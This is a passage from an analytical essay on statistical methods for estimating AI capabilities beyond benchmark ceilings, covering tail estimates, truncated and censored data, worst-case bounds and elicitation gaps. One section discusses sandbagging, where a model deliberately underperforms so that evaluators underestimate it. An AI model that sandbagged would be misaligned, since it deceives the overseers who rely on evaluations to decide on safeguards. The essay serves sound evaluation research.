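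The main experiment, on requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low in 72%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If that 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that fell within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

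Many of those probabilities were extremely small, so even a large relative error could be harmless. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling up to 500 answers per query, which is closer to how people use a model. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they also correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

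The method assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as those in the test. Attackers who adapt to the model's answers break this assumption. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. Each forecast relies on only ten scores, so it can change a good deal with a different test set.

This method cannot find an upper limit below 100%. The straight line on the transformed scale implies that the highest probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. If the true limit were 5%, the forecast would eventually exceed it, however well it fitted the ten highest scores.

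*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries will have a risk above a level τ:

$$P(\text{worst risk}>\tau)=1-F(\tau)^n$$

where F(τ) is the share of queries with a risk of τ or less. The forecasts closely matched the results on new queries. However, the researchers took F directly from the tested queries, and the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The experiment therefore supports the formula for maxima but says little about risks higher than any in the test. The 7,725 queries were also 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals, so they provide less information than 7,725 independent ones.

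### Looking for the highest possible accuracy

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* includes a direct attempt to estimate an endpoint, the highest accuracy that one small model, Qwen3-8B, could achieve with prompts that combine short instructions. On all six benchmarks, the endpoint of the fitted tail equaled the best accuracy already observed, so the researchers dropped the method. A related model for the values of the most useful instructions also failed.

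The paper doesn't establish why the endpoint stuck to the maximum, but the data suggest reasons. The scores were not independent draws, because they came from prompts that the researchers built up one instruction at a time. As the scores levelled off, many ended up close to the maximum, as they would in a distribution with a sharp upper limit. On one benchmark, scores could also change only in steps of 1/30, which produces ties at the top. Some estimators add to the problem, such as the one Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues use, which replaces any estimated endpoint below the sample maximum with the maximum itself.

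The researchers then fitted curves to accuracy as the number of instructions grew and took the level where each curve flattened as the estimated ceiling. In backtests, they fitted the curves to early scores and checked them against later ones. The typical error was about 2 percentage points for prompts four to eight instructions longer. But later scores exceeded the estimated ceiling 27% of the time, compared with a target of 5%.

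For curves fitted to at least eight scores, requiring the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far reduced this to 2.4% over short distances. But on five of the six benchmarks, the resulting ceiling was the best score so far. The curves predicted nearby scores well but gave little evidence about what a much better prompt could achieve.

Another approach avoids the endpoint altogether. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well the best models do for a given amount of training compute. They used quantile regression, which fits a curve so that a chosen share of the data lies below it. To put 98% of models below the curve, the fitting procedure penalises a score above it about 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below. The curve is

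$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{L}{1+\exp(-(a+\beta z))}$$

where z is the logarithm of the compute used to train the base model, and the other letters are fitted constants. At 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the estimate was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. The share above it could therefore have been anywhere from 0% to 4%, instead of the intended 2%. On MATH, better training methods kept raising the curve.

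These curves describe a population of models, so even a perfect curve would not show any particular model's capability ceiling. They also depend on which training methods the population includes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary could be higher if a better method is rare in their data.

### Frontier models are not independent draws

Endpoint estimates require independent values from one distribution, a continuous scale and a process that stays the same. Scores from successive frontier models meet none of these conditions well. Developers build each model on the methods and data of earlier ones, so the scores are not independent. They also deliberately change the process to make the next model better. Benchmark scores are not continuous because they move in steps of one question. The sample is also small, with only dozens of leading models to analyse.

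Steady progress alone can create a false limit. Suppose 16 successive models score 50, 52, 54 and so on up to 80. An analyst who ignores the dates would see scores spread evenly from 50 to 80. Above a threshold of 60, that distribution has a scale of 20 and a shape of −1, which puts the endpoint at 60 + 20 = 80. The newest model would always seem to be at the limit, and the next one would exceed it. Modelling the trend first could remove this error, but the estimated limit for future models would then depend mainly on how the analyst expects the trend to continue.

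Repeated samples from one fixed model come much closer to the assumptions of extreme value theory, because with the same prompt and settings they are independent draws from a single distribution. But if each attempt is scored only as right or wrong, the maximum score is 1 as soon as one attempt succeeds, and the theory adds nothing to pass@k. The theory is useful only when results are measured on a finer scale, such as the speed of a program the model wrote.

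An evaluator could ask a model to write the same program thousands of times, keep the correct versions and estimate the highest speed the model's programs would ever reach. This would be much like estimating one athlete's fastest possible 100 metres from many races. The estimate would apply only to that model, task and setup, since even a new prompt could change the distribution of speeds.

### The limit may belong to the test

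Even a well-estimated endpoint can be a limit of the test rather than of the models. Suppose the latent capability θ of a group of models has no upper limit and an exponential upper tail with scale s, so that P(θ > x) is proportional to exp(−x/s). If the expected score out of 100 follows the logistic item curve with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a high score falls short of 100 by about 100 exp(−θ). The chance of scoring within d points of 100 is therefore proportional to d^(1/s). This is the tail of a distribution with an endpoint of 100 and a shape of −s, so an analyst with excellent data would correctly find a finite endpoint for the scores even though capability has none.

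If capability instead follows a bell curve, the scores still end at 100, but their shape parameter is 0. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues note that a distribution with that value can have either a finite or an infinite endpoint, so the shape parameter alone doesn't show whether the scores have a limit.

An endpoint below 100% is more interesting, but it may still be caused by the test rather than by a limit on the models' capability. An endpoint of 80% could mean that a fifth of the questions are too hard for the models, or that those questions have wrong official answers or need a tool that the evaluators didn't provide. Evaluators would have to examine the unsolved questions to find out.

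Sprint times and lifespans don't have this ambiguity because a second or a year means the same thing at every level. Latent capability has no such unit, so a change of scale can create or remove a limit. For example, replacing θ with 1 − exp(−θ) keeps the models in the same order but gives the scale an upper limit of 1.

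## Which tasks, people and models never enter the data?

Records of very long lives misled researchers partly because some people were missing from the files. AI evaluations have similar gaps. Some benchmark developers discard questions that models can already answer, METR leaves out people who failed a task when it sets the task's length, and outsiders cannot test models that companies keep private. These gaps make the data truncated rather than censored, so we often don't know how many cases are missing.

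### Questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and it went to human reviewers only if the models failed. For multiple-choice questions, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for review.

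A filter that keeps only the questions models fail will keep some that are too hard for them and others on which they were unlucky. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions. The developers try each question once and keep the failures, which leaves about 800. The model's recorded score on those 800 is 0%, but it will score about 20% if the developers run it again. The increase would look like progress even though the model had not changed.

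The rebound is smaller if the questions differ in difficulty. If m is the model's average success rate on all the original questions and v is the variance of that rate between questions, the expected score on the rerun is

$$r = m - \frac{v}{1-m}$$

If the model has a 40% chance of solving each of half the questions and never solves the others, m is still 20% but the rerun gives 15%. If it always solves 200 questions and never solves the other 800, the rerun gives 0%. METR's data are closer to the second case, since repeated attempts at the same task usually give the same result.

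Models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 13.4% (o3-mini, on the text-only questions) on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly by design. They attribute the non-zero scores to randomness in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Randomness can't fully explain the scores of models that weren't used in the filtering, because the filtering hadn't reduced their scores to zero.

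Filtering can also distort rankings. Suppose models A and B each answer half of 1,000 questions correctly, and A's success on a question is unrelated to B's. If the developers keep only the 500 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 50%, although they are equally capable. Real models tend to get the same questions right, so the distortion is usually smaller, but it still favours models that were not used for filtering.

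Fewer than one in five logged attempts to submit a question to Humanity's Last Exam produced a question for review, which gives a rough idea of how much is missing. The share of distinct questions that reached review is uncertain because contributors could revise a question and try again. Because of this filtering, a model with a low score on the exam might still do well on unfiltered questions written by experts.

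### Tasks that are too messy to grade

METR also mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, which it acknowledges could introduce selection bias (METR, 2026). The tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with other people. The choice of tasks can affect estimates far more than the choice of curve. When METR applied the same method to other kinds of work, time horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen.

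Automatic grading excludes further tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it favours clear-cut tasks over the messy tasks of real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts METR-style horizons at 33 times the horizon OpenAI found for its internal work and 41 times the one Google found. This comparison is rough because Naam derived the METR-style figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's tests. Real work may also include requests that nobody could have completed, which would shorten the internal horizons. The missing messy tasks probably explain some of the gap, but these figures don't show how much.

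### People who stopped before they finished

Suppose four people try one of METR's tasks. Two succeed, after 3 and 5 hours, and two stop at 8 hours without a solution. METR would use the geometric mean of the successful times, √(3 × 5) or about 3.9 hours, as the task's length. That is less than half the 8 hours that the other two each spent without finishing.

Survival analysis would keep those two attempts as right-censored at 8 hours. Under an exponential model, the estimated mean is the total time worked divided by the number of successes, (3 + 5 + 8 + 8)/2, or 12 hours. Part of the increase from 3.9 to 12 comes from switching to a different kind of average. The table separates the two effects and adds a lognormal model for comparison:

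| Treatment of the four attempts | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 3.9 h | 4.0 h |
| Exponential, stopped attempts censored | 6.7 h | 12 h |
| Lognormal, stopped attempts censored | 7.3 h | 9.5 h |

On METR's own kind of average, then, keeping the stopped attempts makes this task a little less than twice as long.

Both models assume that someone who stops at 8 hours would have had the same chance of finishing by any later time as someone who is still working at that point. This is reasonable if everyone had an 8-hour limit, or if the two people who stopped had to leave for another appointment. If they gave up because they were stuck, they would probably have needed longer than the models predict. They might never have finished, and then the mean time for all four people doesn't exist.

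METR left failed attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had nothing to do with the task. If the reasons were unrelated, the right treatment would be to keep the attempts as censored observations. Dropping them would make tasks look too short, because a person who needs 10 hours has more time to be interrupted than one who needs 2. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on human reliability because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks. Low motivation is harder to handle than unrelated interruptions, because people with little incentive may be quickest to quit when the work is going badly, which would be dependent censoring.

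In November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts increased horizons by 28% to 47%, which would raise a 12-hour horizon to between 15 and 18 hours. That difference equals two to three months of progress if horizons double every six months, though the doubling time hardly changed. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

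Other choices about whose times to use and how to average them have effects of similar size. METR estimates that using the ordinary mean of successful times instead of the geometric mean would increase its estimates of task length by about 25%. Using the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would lower the estimates because they would finish faster than the professionals METR hired.

Reanalyzing failed attempts can't help with tasks that nobody attempted. METR estimates a task's length both when nobody tried it and when everyone who tried it failed, but in the second case the failed attempts at least suggest a lower limit. Most of the longer tasks have no human times, and METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

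### Models and results that stay inside companies

METR's public chart and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues include only public models. METR also warns that it may measure a model late or skip it. Public results therefore trail the best existing models by an unknown amount. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an unreleased model two months ahead of the public ones would have a horizon about 1.5 times as long, and one eight months ahead, nearly five times as long.

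The delay between development and release affects the measured growth rate only if the delay changes. Suppose the best internal models double their horizon every four months, and the delay grows from two months to six over a year. Public models then gain only eight months of progress in twelve months, and their horizon appears to double every six months.

Companies sometimes show outside evaluators evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic gave METR access to such evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted from the published report most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

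The non-public data seem to have mattered in a related review. METR used a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other internal data to examine the company's assessment of the risks from automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared in November, almost four months after 15 July.

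METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted evidence resembles a censored observation because readers know it exists. When a company publishes nothing, readers have no such list and the sample is truncated.

Naam could use internal data from OpenAI and Google but little or none from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. Such gaps could bias estimates of the frontier in either direction. Companies that hide results to protect a technical lead will tend to hide their strongest ones, which makes the frontier look weaker than it is. It will look stronger than it is if companies publish only flattering results.

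### What the corrections need to know

Analysts can correct for truncation if they know enough about how the data were selected. The correction is simple for filtered questions if the model's success rates on all the submitted questions follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If the developers keep only questions that the model fails n times in a row, its success rates on those questions follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β + n. An analyst can therefore run the model again on the published questions, fit a beta distribution to the results and subtract n from the second parameter to recover the original distribution.

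The estimate of the model's average on the original questions depends heavily on n, the number of attempts per question the filter used. Suppose the reruns fit a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 5.8, which has a mean of 3.3%. The model's average on the original questions was then 4% if the filter used one attempt per question and 20% if it used five.

The correction also depends on the assumed distribution. Suppose contributors had submitted another 10,000 questions that the model always answers correctly. None would pass the filter, so the published benchmark and any reruns would be the same. *Statistical Methods for Astronomy* (2012) therefore recommends the likelihood approach when analysts know the form of the distribution in advance. A log of rejected questions would help because it would show how many are missing.

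Astronomers have a method that doesn't assume a form. Telescopes detect faint objects only if they are close enough, so each object has its own limit, the lowest brightness at which the survey would have detected it at that distance. In 1971 the astrophysicist Donald Lynden-Bell devised an estimator that works like Kaplan–Meier but compares each object only with those that the survey could have detected at the same brightness:

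$$\hat S(x)=\prod_{x_i\le x}\left(1-\frac{1}{N_i}\right), \qquad N_i=\#\{j: t_j\le x_i\le x_j\}$$

Here xᵢ is the value for case i, tⱼ is the limit for case j, and Nᵢ is the number of cases in the comparison.

Nobody seems to have published an application of Lynden-Bell's method to AI benchmarks, but a small example shows how it might work. Suppose developers collect tasks in two rounds. In the first, they keep only tasks longer than 1 hour and get tasks of 2, 3, 6 and 10 hours. Models have improved by the second round, so the developers keep only tasks longer than 4 hours and get tasks of 5, 8 and 12 hours. Five of the seven tasks, or 71%, are longer than 4 hours. Lynden-Bell's method compares the 2-hour and 3-hour tasks only with others from the first round, so it estimates this share as 3/4 × 2/3, or 50%. This implies that the developers discarded about three tasks of between 1 and 4 hours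 in the second round. The method can't estimate how many tasks were shorter than 1 hour.

*Statistical Methods for Astronomy* explains that the limits must be independent of the true values. Benchmark developers would probably violate this condition, because they tend to look for longer tasks, as well as raise the minimum length, when models improve. The tasks collected before and after the change would therefore come from different populations.

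The estimator is also unreliable where few cases are comparable. *Nonparametric Methods for Doubly Truncated Data* gives an example with quasars, which are very bright and distant objects. At one point near the edge of the data, only two quasars were in the comparison, so the estimated share beyond that point fell straight to 50%. A smooth curve gave 72%. In simulations, estimates from such curves had about half the standard deviation of those from a similar estimator with no assumed form, but they are biased if the assumed form is wrong. *Effect of spectral index distribution on estimating the AGN radio luminosity function* (2016) describes the same trade-off when astronomers combine surveys with different limits, and notes that theory offers little guidance on which form to assume. Benchmark developers have no better guidance on how task difficulty is distributed.

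A simpler correction weights each case by one over its probability of selection. In the earlier example where the rerun gave 15%, the model succeeded 40% of the time on about 300 of the remaining questions. Each of these had a 60% chance of passing the filter, so each should count as 1.67 questions. The 500 questions that the model never solves were certain to pass, so each counts once. The weighted average is 20%, the correct figure for the original set.

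Analysts would have to estimate those probabilities from reruns. A question that the model solves 95% of the time would count as 20, so a few such questions could dominate the result. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping a random 5% of the questions that models solve and counting each as 20. The probabilities would then be known exactly, and even questions that models always solve would have a chance of entering the sample. For human times, METR would need to know how likely a person who needs 10 hours is to persist that long, which it could estimate from records of when and why people stopped.

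None of these corrections works well for unreleased models. A developer's decision to release a model may depend on the model's capability, which would break the independence that Lynden-Bell's method requires. Nobody outside the companies knows the form of the distribution or the probabilities of release. If a company never lets outsiders test its strongest models, those models have zero probability of selection, and no weighting of the public models can make up for their absence.

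## What can be concluded when a model may be able to do more than it showed?

Evaluators often stop a run because of how it is going, which is a form of dependent censoring. For example, if an agent seems stuck, they may end the run to save money and record it as unfinished. Kaplan–Meier and other standard survival methods then assume that the stopped run had the same prospects as the runs that continued, which is probably wrong because the agent seemed stuck.

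### How stopping distorts an estimate

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, of which 50 would succeed after 2 million tokens and 50 are stuck and would never succeed. If the evaluator stops 40 runs at random after 1 million tokens, about 30 of the remaining 60 succeed, and Kaplan–Meier correctly gives a success rate of about 50%. If the evaluator can recognise stuck runs and stops 40 of those instead, 50 of the remaining 60 succeed, and Kaplan–Meier gives 83%.

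Automatic stopping rules can have the same effect. McFadyen and colleagues used an AI judge to end a run after three or more consecutive answers that meant the same thing. The runs this rule ended were probably less promising than the others.

Weak agent software causes a similar problem. If the software crashes on tasks with many steps, most of the missing results come from the hardest tasks. Leaving those tasks out overstates the model's ability, but counting them as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of them with better software.

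A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Standard methods would then underestimate its ability, because its failures would depend on the ability it was hiding. Refusals have a similar effect without any intent to mislead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that refusals lowered scores on several tests of biological and chemical risk. Anthropic therefore ran those tests on an earlier version without the safeguards, but that version still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic also monitored for sandbagging and found none.

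Stopping unpromising runs makes standard estimates too high, while sandbagging and refusals make them too low. If both might be happening, evaluators don't know the direction of the error.

### Why more records of the same kind don't help

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that analysts can't detect dependent censoring from the times of events and stoppings alone, even with unlimited data. Any set of records is consistent with an explanation in which event times and stopping times are independent, and with infinitely many in which they are dependent.

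Some model that assumes independence will always fit the data, so a good fit is not evidence of independence. Tsiatis observed that researchers who assumed independence were often satisfied when their calculations matched the data.

His example has two causes of death. Y₁ is the age at which a person would die if only the first cause existed, and Y₂ is the same for the second. With one of his choices of numbers, the probability of escaping the first cause until t₁ and the second until t₂ is

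$$P(Y_1>t_1,\;Y_2>t_2)=\exp(-0.1t_1-0.2t_2-0.02t_1t_2)$$

If only the first cause existed, 37% of people would survive to age 10 (in arbitrary units). An analyst who assumed the two causes were independent would estimate 14%, no matter how many deaths were recorded. If we treat the first cause as success and the second as stopping, the true success rate by time 10 is 63%, but the analyst would estimate 86%.

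Explanatory variables for each case can make the distribution identifiable, under conditions given in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989). For AI agents, these variables might include how long each task takes a human. But analysts must then assume a form for the variables' effect, for example that they multiply the hazard by a constant. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) notes that more recent methods also restrict the dependence to get a single answer. Its own method makes no assumption about the dependence and gives a range instead.

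The error may be small if censoring depends only weakly on the outcome. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated the error for a population of five equal groups with different death rates, in which about two-thirds of people left observation before they died. When the groups with the highest death rates also left fastest, Kaplan–Meier gave a survival rate of 48% when the true rate was 40%. When those groups left slowest, it gave 32%. They found large errors only when censoring was heavy and closely related to the death rate. An evaluator who stops many runs and is good at identifying hopeless ones creates both conditions.

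### Worst-case bounds

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 55, gives wrong answers to 20 and reaches the token limit on the other 25. We can find the range of possible success rates with a larger budget by splitting the rate into two parts:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{success}\mid\text{finished})\,P(\text{finished})+P(\text{success}\mid\text{stopped})\,P(\text{stopped})$$

The finished tasks contribute 55/75 × 0.75, or 55%, to the success rate. The stopped tasks contribute between 0% and 25%. If the 20 wrong answers are final, the success rate with a larger budget is between 55% and 80%. If a larger budget would let the agent correct its wrong answers, the upper limit is 100%.

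Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer to a range without determining it. The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes, so while a quarter of the runs end at the limit, no number of tasks would make it narrower than 25 points. If the 100 tasks are a random sample, sampling error widens the range to about 47% to 87%. With 10,000 tasks, it would be about 54% to 81%.

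In 1976 the epidemiologist Peterson derived similar bounds for cases whose observation ends at different times. For any token budget, the lower bound counts only the successes seen by that point, and the upper bound adds every run stopped by then. When the evaluator stops 40 stuck runs, the bounds at 2 million tokens are 50% and 90%. They include the true rate of 50%, which the Kaplan–Meier estimate missed by 33 points. According to Bedford and Meilijson's *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Peterson's bounds are as tight as possible at each point, but Crowder later recognised that tighter bounds are possible for the curve as a whole.

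McFadyen and colleagues published enough detail to calculate bounds for real agents. In these runs, the models learned whether each answer was correct and could keep trying:

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Reached the token limit | Range if repeated answers are final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 65.8–79.0% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 64.7–69.7% |
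| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 49.5–53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 68.7–69.0% |

The range for SWE-Bench Pro is very narrow only if a model that repeated its answer would never have found a better one. Without that assumption, all four upper limits are 100%. The ranges also cover only what the models could achieve by continuing the same runs. Even if the assumption holds, a model could solve more tasks by starting again.

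Censoring also limits how well evaluators can score forecasts of when a run will end. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (2026) derives bounds for one score, which adds up the forecast's squared error over time. When a run is stopped before the forecast's median, the time by which the forecast gave it a 50% chance of ending, the forecast scores best if the run would have ended at the median. It scores worst if the run would have ended immediately after it was stopped or lasted until the end of the scoring period.

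### What it costs to narrow the range

A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes under different assumptions about the missing outcomes. The next table does this for the agent that solved 55 tasks and reached the limit on 25, treating the 20 wrong answers as final:

| Assumption about the 25 stopped tasks | Success rate with a larger budget | When the assumption would fail |
|---|---|---|
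| None | 55–80% | |
| They succeed no more often than the finished tasks (73%) | 55–73% | The agent was making steady progress on long tasks |
| They succeed at least half as often as the finished tasks, but no more often | 64–73% | As above, or most of the stopped runs were stuck |
| They succeed exactly as often as the finished tasks | 73% | The limit stopped easier or harder tasks than average |

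Each added assumption gives a more precise answer that is less likely to be right. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. He is particularly critical of the last assumption, that outcomes are missing at random. Researchers often make it because it gives a single number, but he thinks it is rarely credible outside well-run randomised experiments.

In Slud and Rubinstein's method, the analyst chooses a ratio ρ, the hazard for cases that have already left observation divided by the hazard for those still under observation. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, while 0 and infinity give Peterson's bounds. Slud and Rubinstein applied the method to 167 men in a prostate cancer trial who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating deaths from stroke or pulmonary embolism as censoring. The bounds on the share who would have avoided a fatal heart attack for 51 months were 17%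 and 43%. Assuming ρ was between one half and 2 narrowed the range to 26–36%.

That assumption would be badly wrong for the evaluator who stops 40 stuck runs. With ρ between one half and 2, the estimated success rate is between about 74% and 89%, but the true rate is 50% because the stopped runs had no chance of success (ρ = 0). Evaluators should base the range of ρ on why they stopped the runs. If they used a fixed token limit, a moderate range may be reasonable. If they stopped runs that looked hopeless, the range should extend down to 0.

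It also matters whether the data could prove an assumption wrong. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, points out that data can't refute an assumption about only the missing outcomes, but may refute one about the whole population. In the example with 55 solved tasks, the records can't disprove the assumption that half of the stopped tasks would have succeeded. But they do rule out an overall success rate of 85% if the wrong answers are final.

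Comparing several groups can also narrow the range. In Manski's medical example, the survival rates of three clinicians' patients could be 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, given the data. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. Evaluators could do something similar by randomly assigning tasks to teams that use the same agent but different stopping rules. If the teams' ranges didn't overlap and sampling error couldn't explain the gap, the teams would have to differ in something besides their stopping rules.

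### How large elicitation gaps have been

All of these bounds assume the evaluators keep the same prompts and tools. A model may do much better with different ones, and researchers call the difference an elicitation gap. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompting and agent software. They estimated that most of them improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. These estimates are for models much weaker than today's.

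*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 METR work in which the elicitation method affected results on some agent tasks much more than the model version did.

McFadyen and colleagues provide more recent measurements, from six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the average gain from letting a model submit more than one answer, and the gain from dividing one long run's token budget among ten shorter runs:

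| Benchmark | Gain from repeated answers (points) | Gain from ten shorter runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| TerminalBench | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 6.4 | 2.8 |

In both columns, models get credit for the best answer, even on HealthBench, where they often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

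The gap depends on the task and the technique, and evaluators can't assume that a gap measured on one model applies to the next. Newer models usually gained less from being restarted, and on FrontierMath the three newest models in the study did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. But newer models benefited more from larger token budgets.

These measurements are themselves lower bounds on the elicitation gap. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, with one type of agent software and no fine-tuning, and a better method could reveal a larger gap.

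### Showing that a model can't do something

If a model completes a dangerous task under realistic conditions, evaluators know it can do that task without having to estimate how much further its ability extends. Successes can support conclusions such as OpenAI's (2026) classification of GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability.

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards often needs to show that the model falls short of some threshold. Failures are much weaker evidence of this than successes are of capability. After 100 failed attempts, the upper limit of about 3% on the success rate applies only to the setup tested. If better elicitation could triple the odds of success, the limit rises to 8%, and if it could multiply them by ten, to 23%. The 100 failures do not show which multiplier is right.

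When earlier models failed nearly all of a test that was much easier than a dangerous activity, they probably could not carry out the activity, even if the elicitation gap was large. By early 2026, leading models were passing many such tests. Soon afterwards, METR could say only that the strongest models had time horizons of at least 16 hours. Some evaluators expected that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities.

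Developers can build harder tests, but timing people on long tasks is expensive, and models might learn to solve the tasks before the test is ready.

### What developers do with saturated tests

In its system card of September 2026, Anthropic said it did not run its automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had already passed the best human results on many of them. It asked instead whether the model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress. Staff who had used the model extensively judged that it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior ones. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. It rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, partly because its most concrete tests had saturated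 and it saw early signs of acceleration.

In a test of running online influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with higher risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Saturation alone would not be a reason to doubt a high score. The simulated targets are a better reason, since they may be easier to persuade than real people.

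The lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two relevant tests, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards required for a model that had.

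The higher threshold covers models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it, mainly because specialists who worked with the model found that it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made errors that only experts would notice. None of them gave it the top score of 4 for usefulness. But two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Some of that difference may come from how well each expert used the model.

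Other details in the system card also weaken the conclusion. In a defensive exercise on crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the work of specialist teams from that of generalists, all of whom had help from the model. Anthropic also suspects that some weaknesses were more pronounced in the version the specialists tested than in the released model, so part of the evidence for an upper limit may have come from a weaker version. This modestly reduced Anthropic's confidence.

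### Can other evidence replace the benchmarks?

Developers argue that day-to-day use, expert testing and measurements of real effects can support an upper limit on a model's capability when benchmarks no longer do. This argument is strongest for AI research, because real research has no maximum score and an AI company has a strong incentive to get as much work as possible out of its models. If a model could replace most of the company's staff, they would probably notice. But they might take months to find the best way to use it, and outsiders may reasonably distrust a company's opinion of its own product.

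The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody is carrying out the dangerous activity and recording the results. Anthropic has to rely on exercises with small groups of people over short periods. It acknowledges that getting as much scientific help as possible from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy also puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Overall risk also depends on safeguards, so a developer can accept more uncertainty about whether a model has a capability if the safeguards would work in both cases.

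Manski similarly recommends considering every possibility within the bounds and choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret, which is the largest amount by which its outcome could fall short of the best action's. Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve at least 70% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the bounds on its success rate are 55% and 80%. Adding unnecessary safeguards would cause a loss of 1 unit, and leaving out necessary ones would cause a loss of 10. The maximum regret is 1 with safeguards and 10 without them, so the developer should add them without waiting to learn the exact success rate.

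This rule ignores how likely each possibility is. If evaluators never treat a failure as final, the upper bound is always 100%, and with these costs the rule would require safeguards for every model, however weak. To avoid that, a developer would need evidence that lowers the upper bound, such as a lack of further successes in runs with much larger budgets and better tools.

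## How can an estimate above the test ceiling be checked?

Evaluators can't check an estimate above a benchmark's ceiling against the benchmark's own results, but they can test the method by imposing a lower ceiling. They hide part of the data, estimate it from the rest and compare the estimate with what they hid. Hujar capped pupils' scores, and the study of transcripts from solved tasks treated older benchmarks as saturated.

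### Hiding results that are already known

The data to hide depends on which limit the estimate goes beyond. To test estimates beyond the hardest tasks, METR could remove every task longer than 2 hours and estimate models' time horizons from the rest. To test estimates beyond a token cap, evaluators could take runs of up to 10 million tokens and predict the final success rate from the first million tokens of each run. For repeated attempts, they could predict the results of 10,000 attempts from the first 100.

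A full test could go like this:

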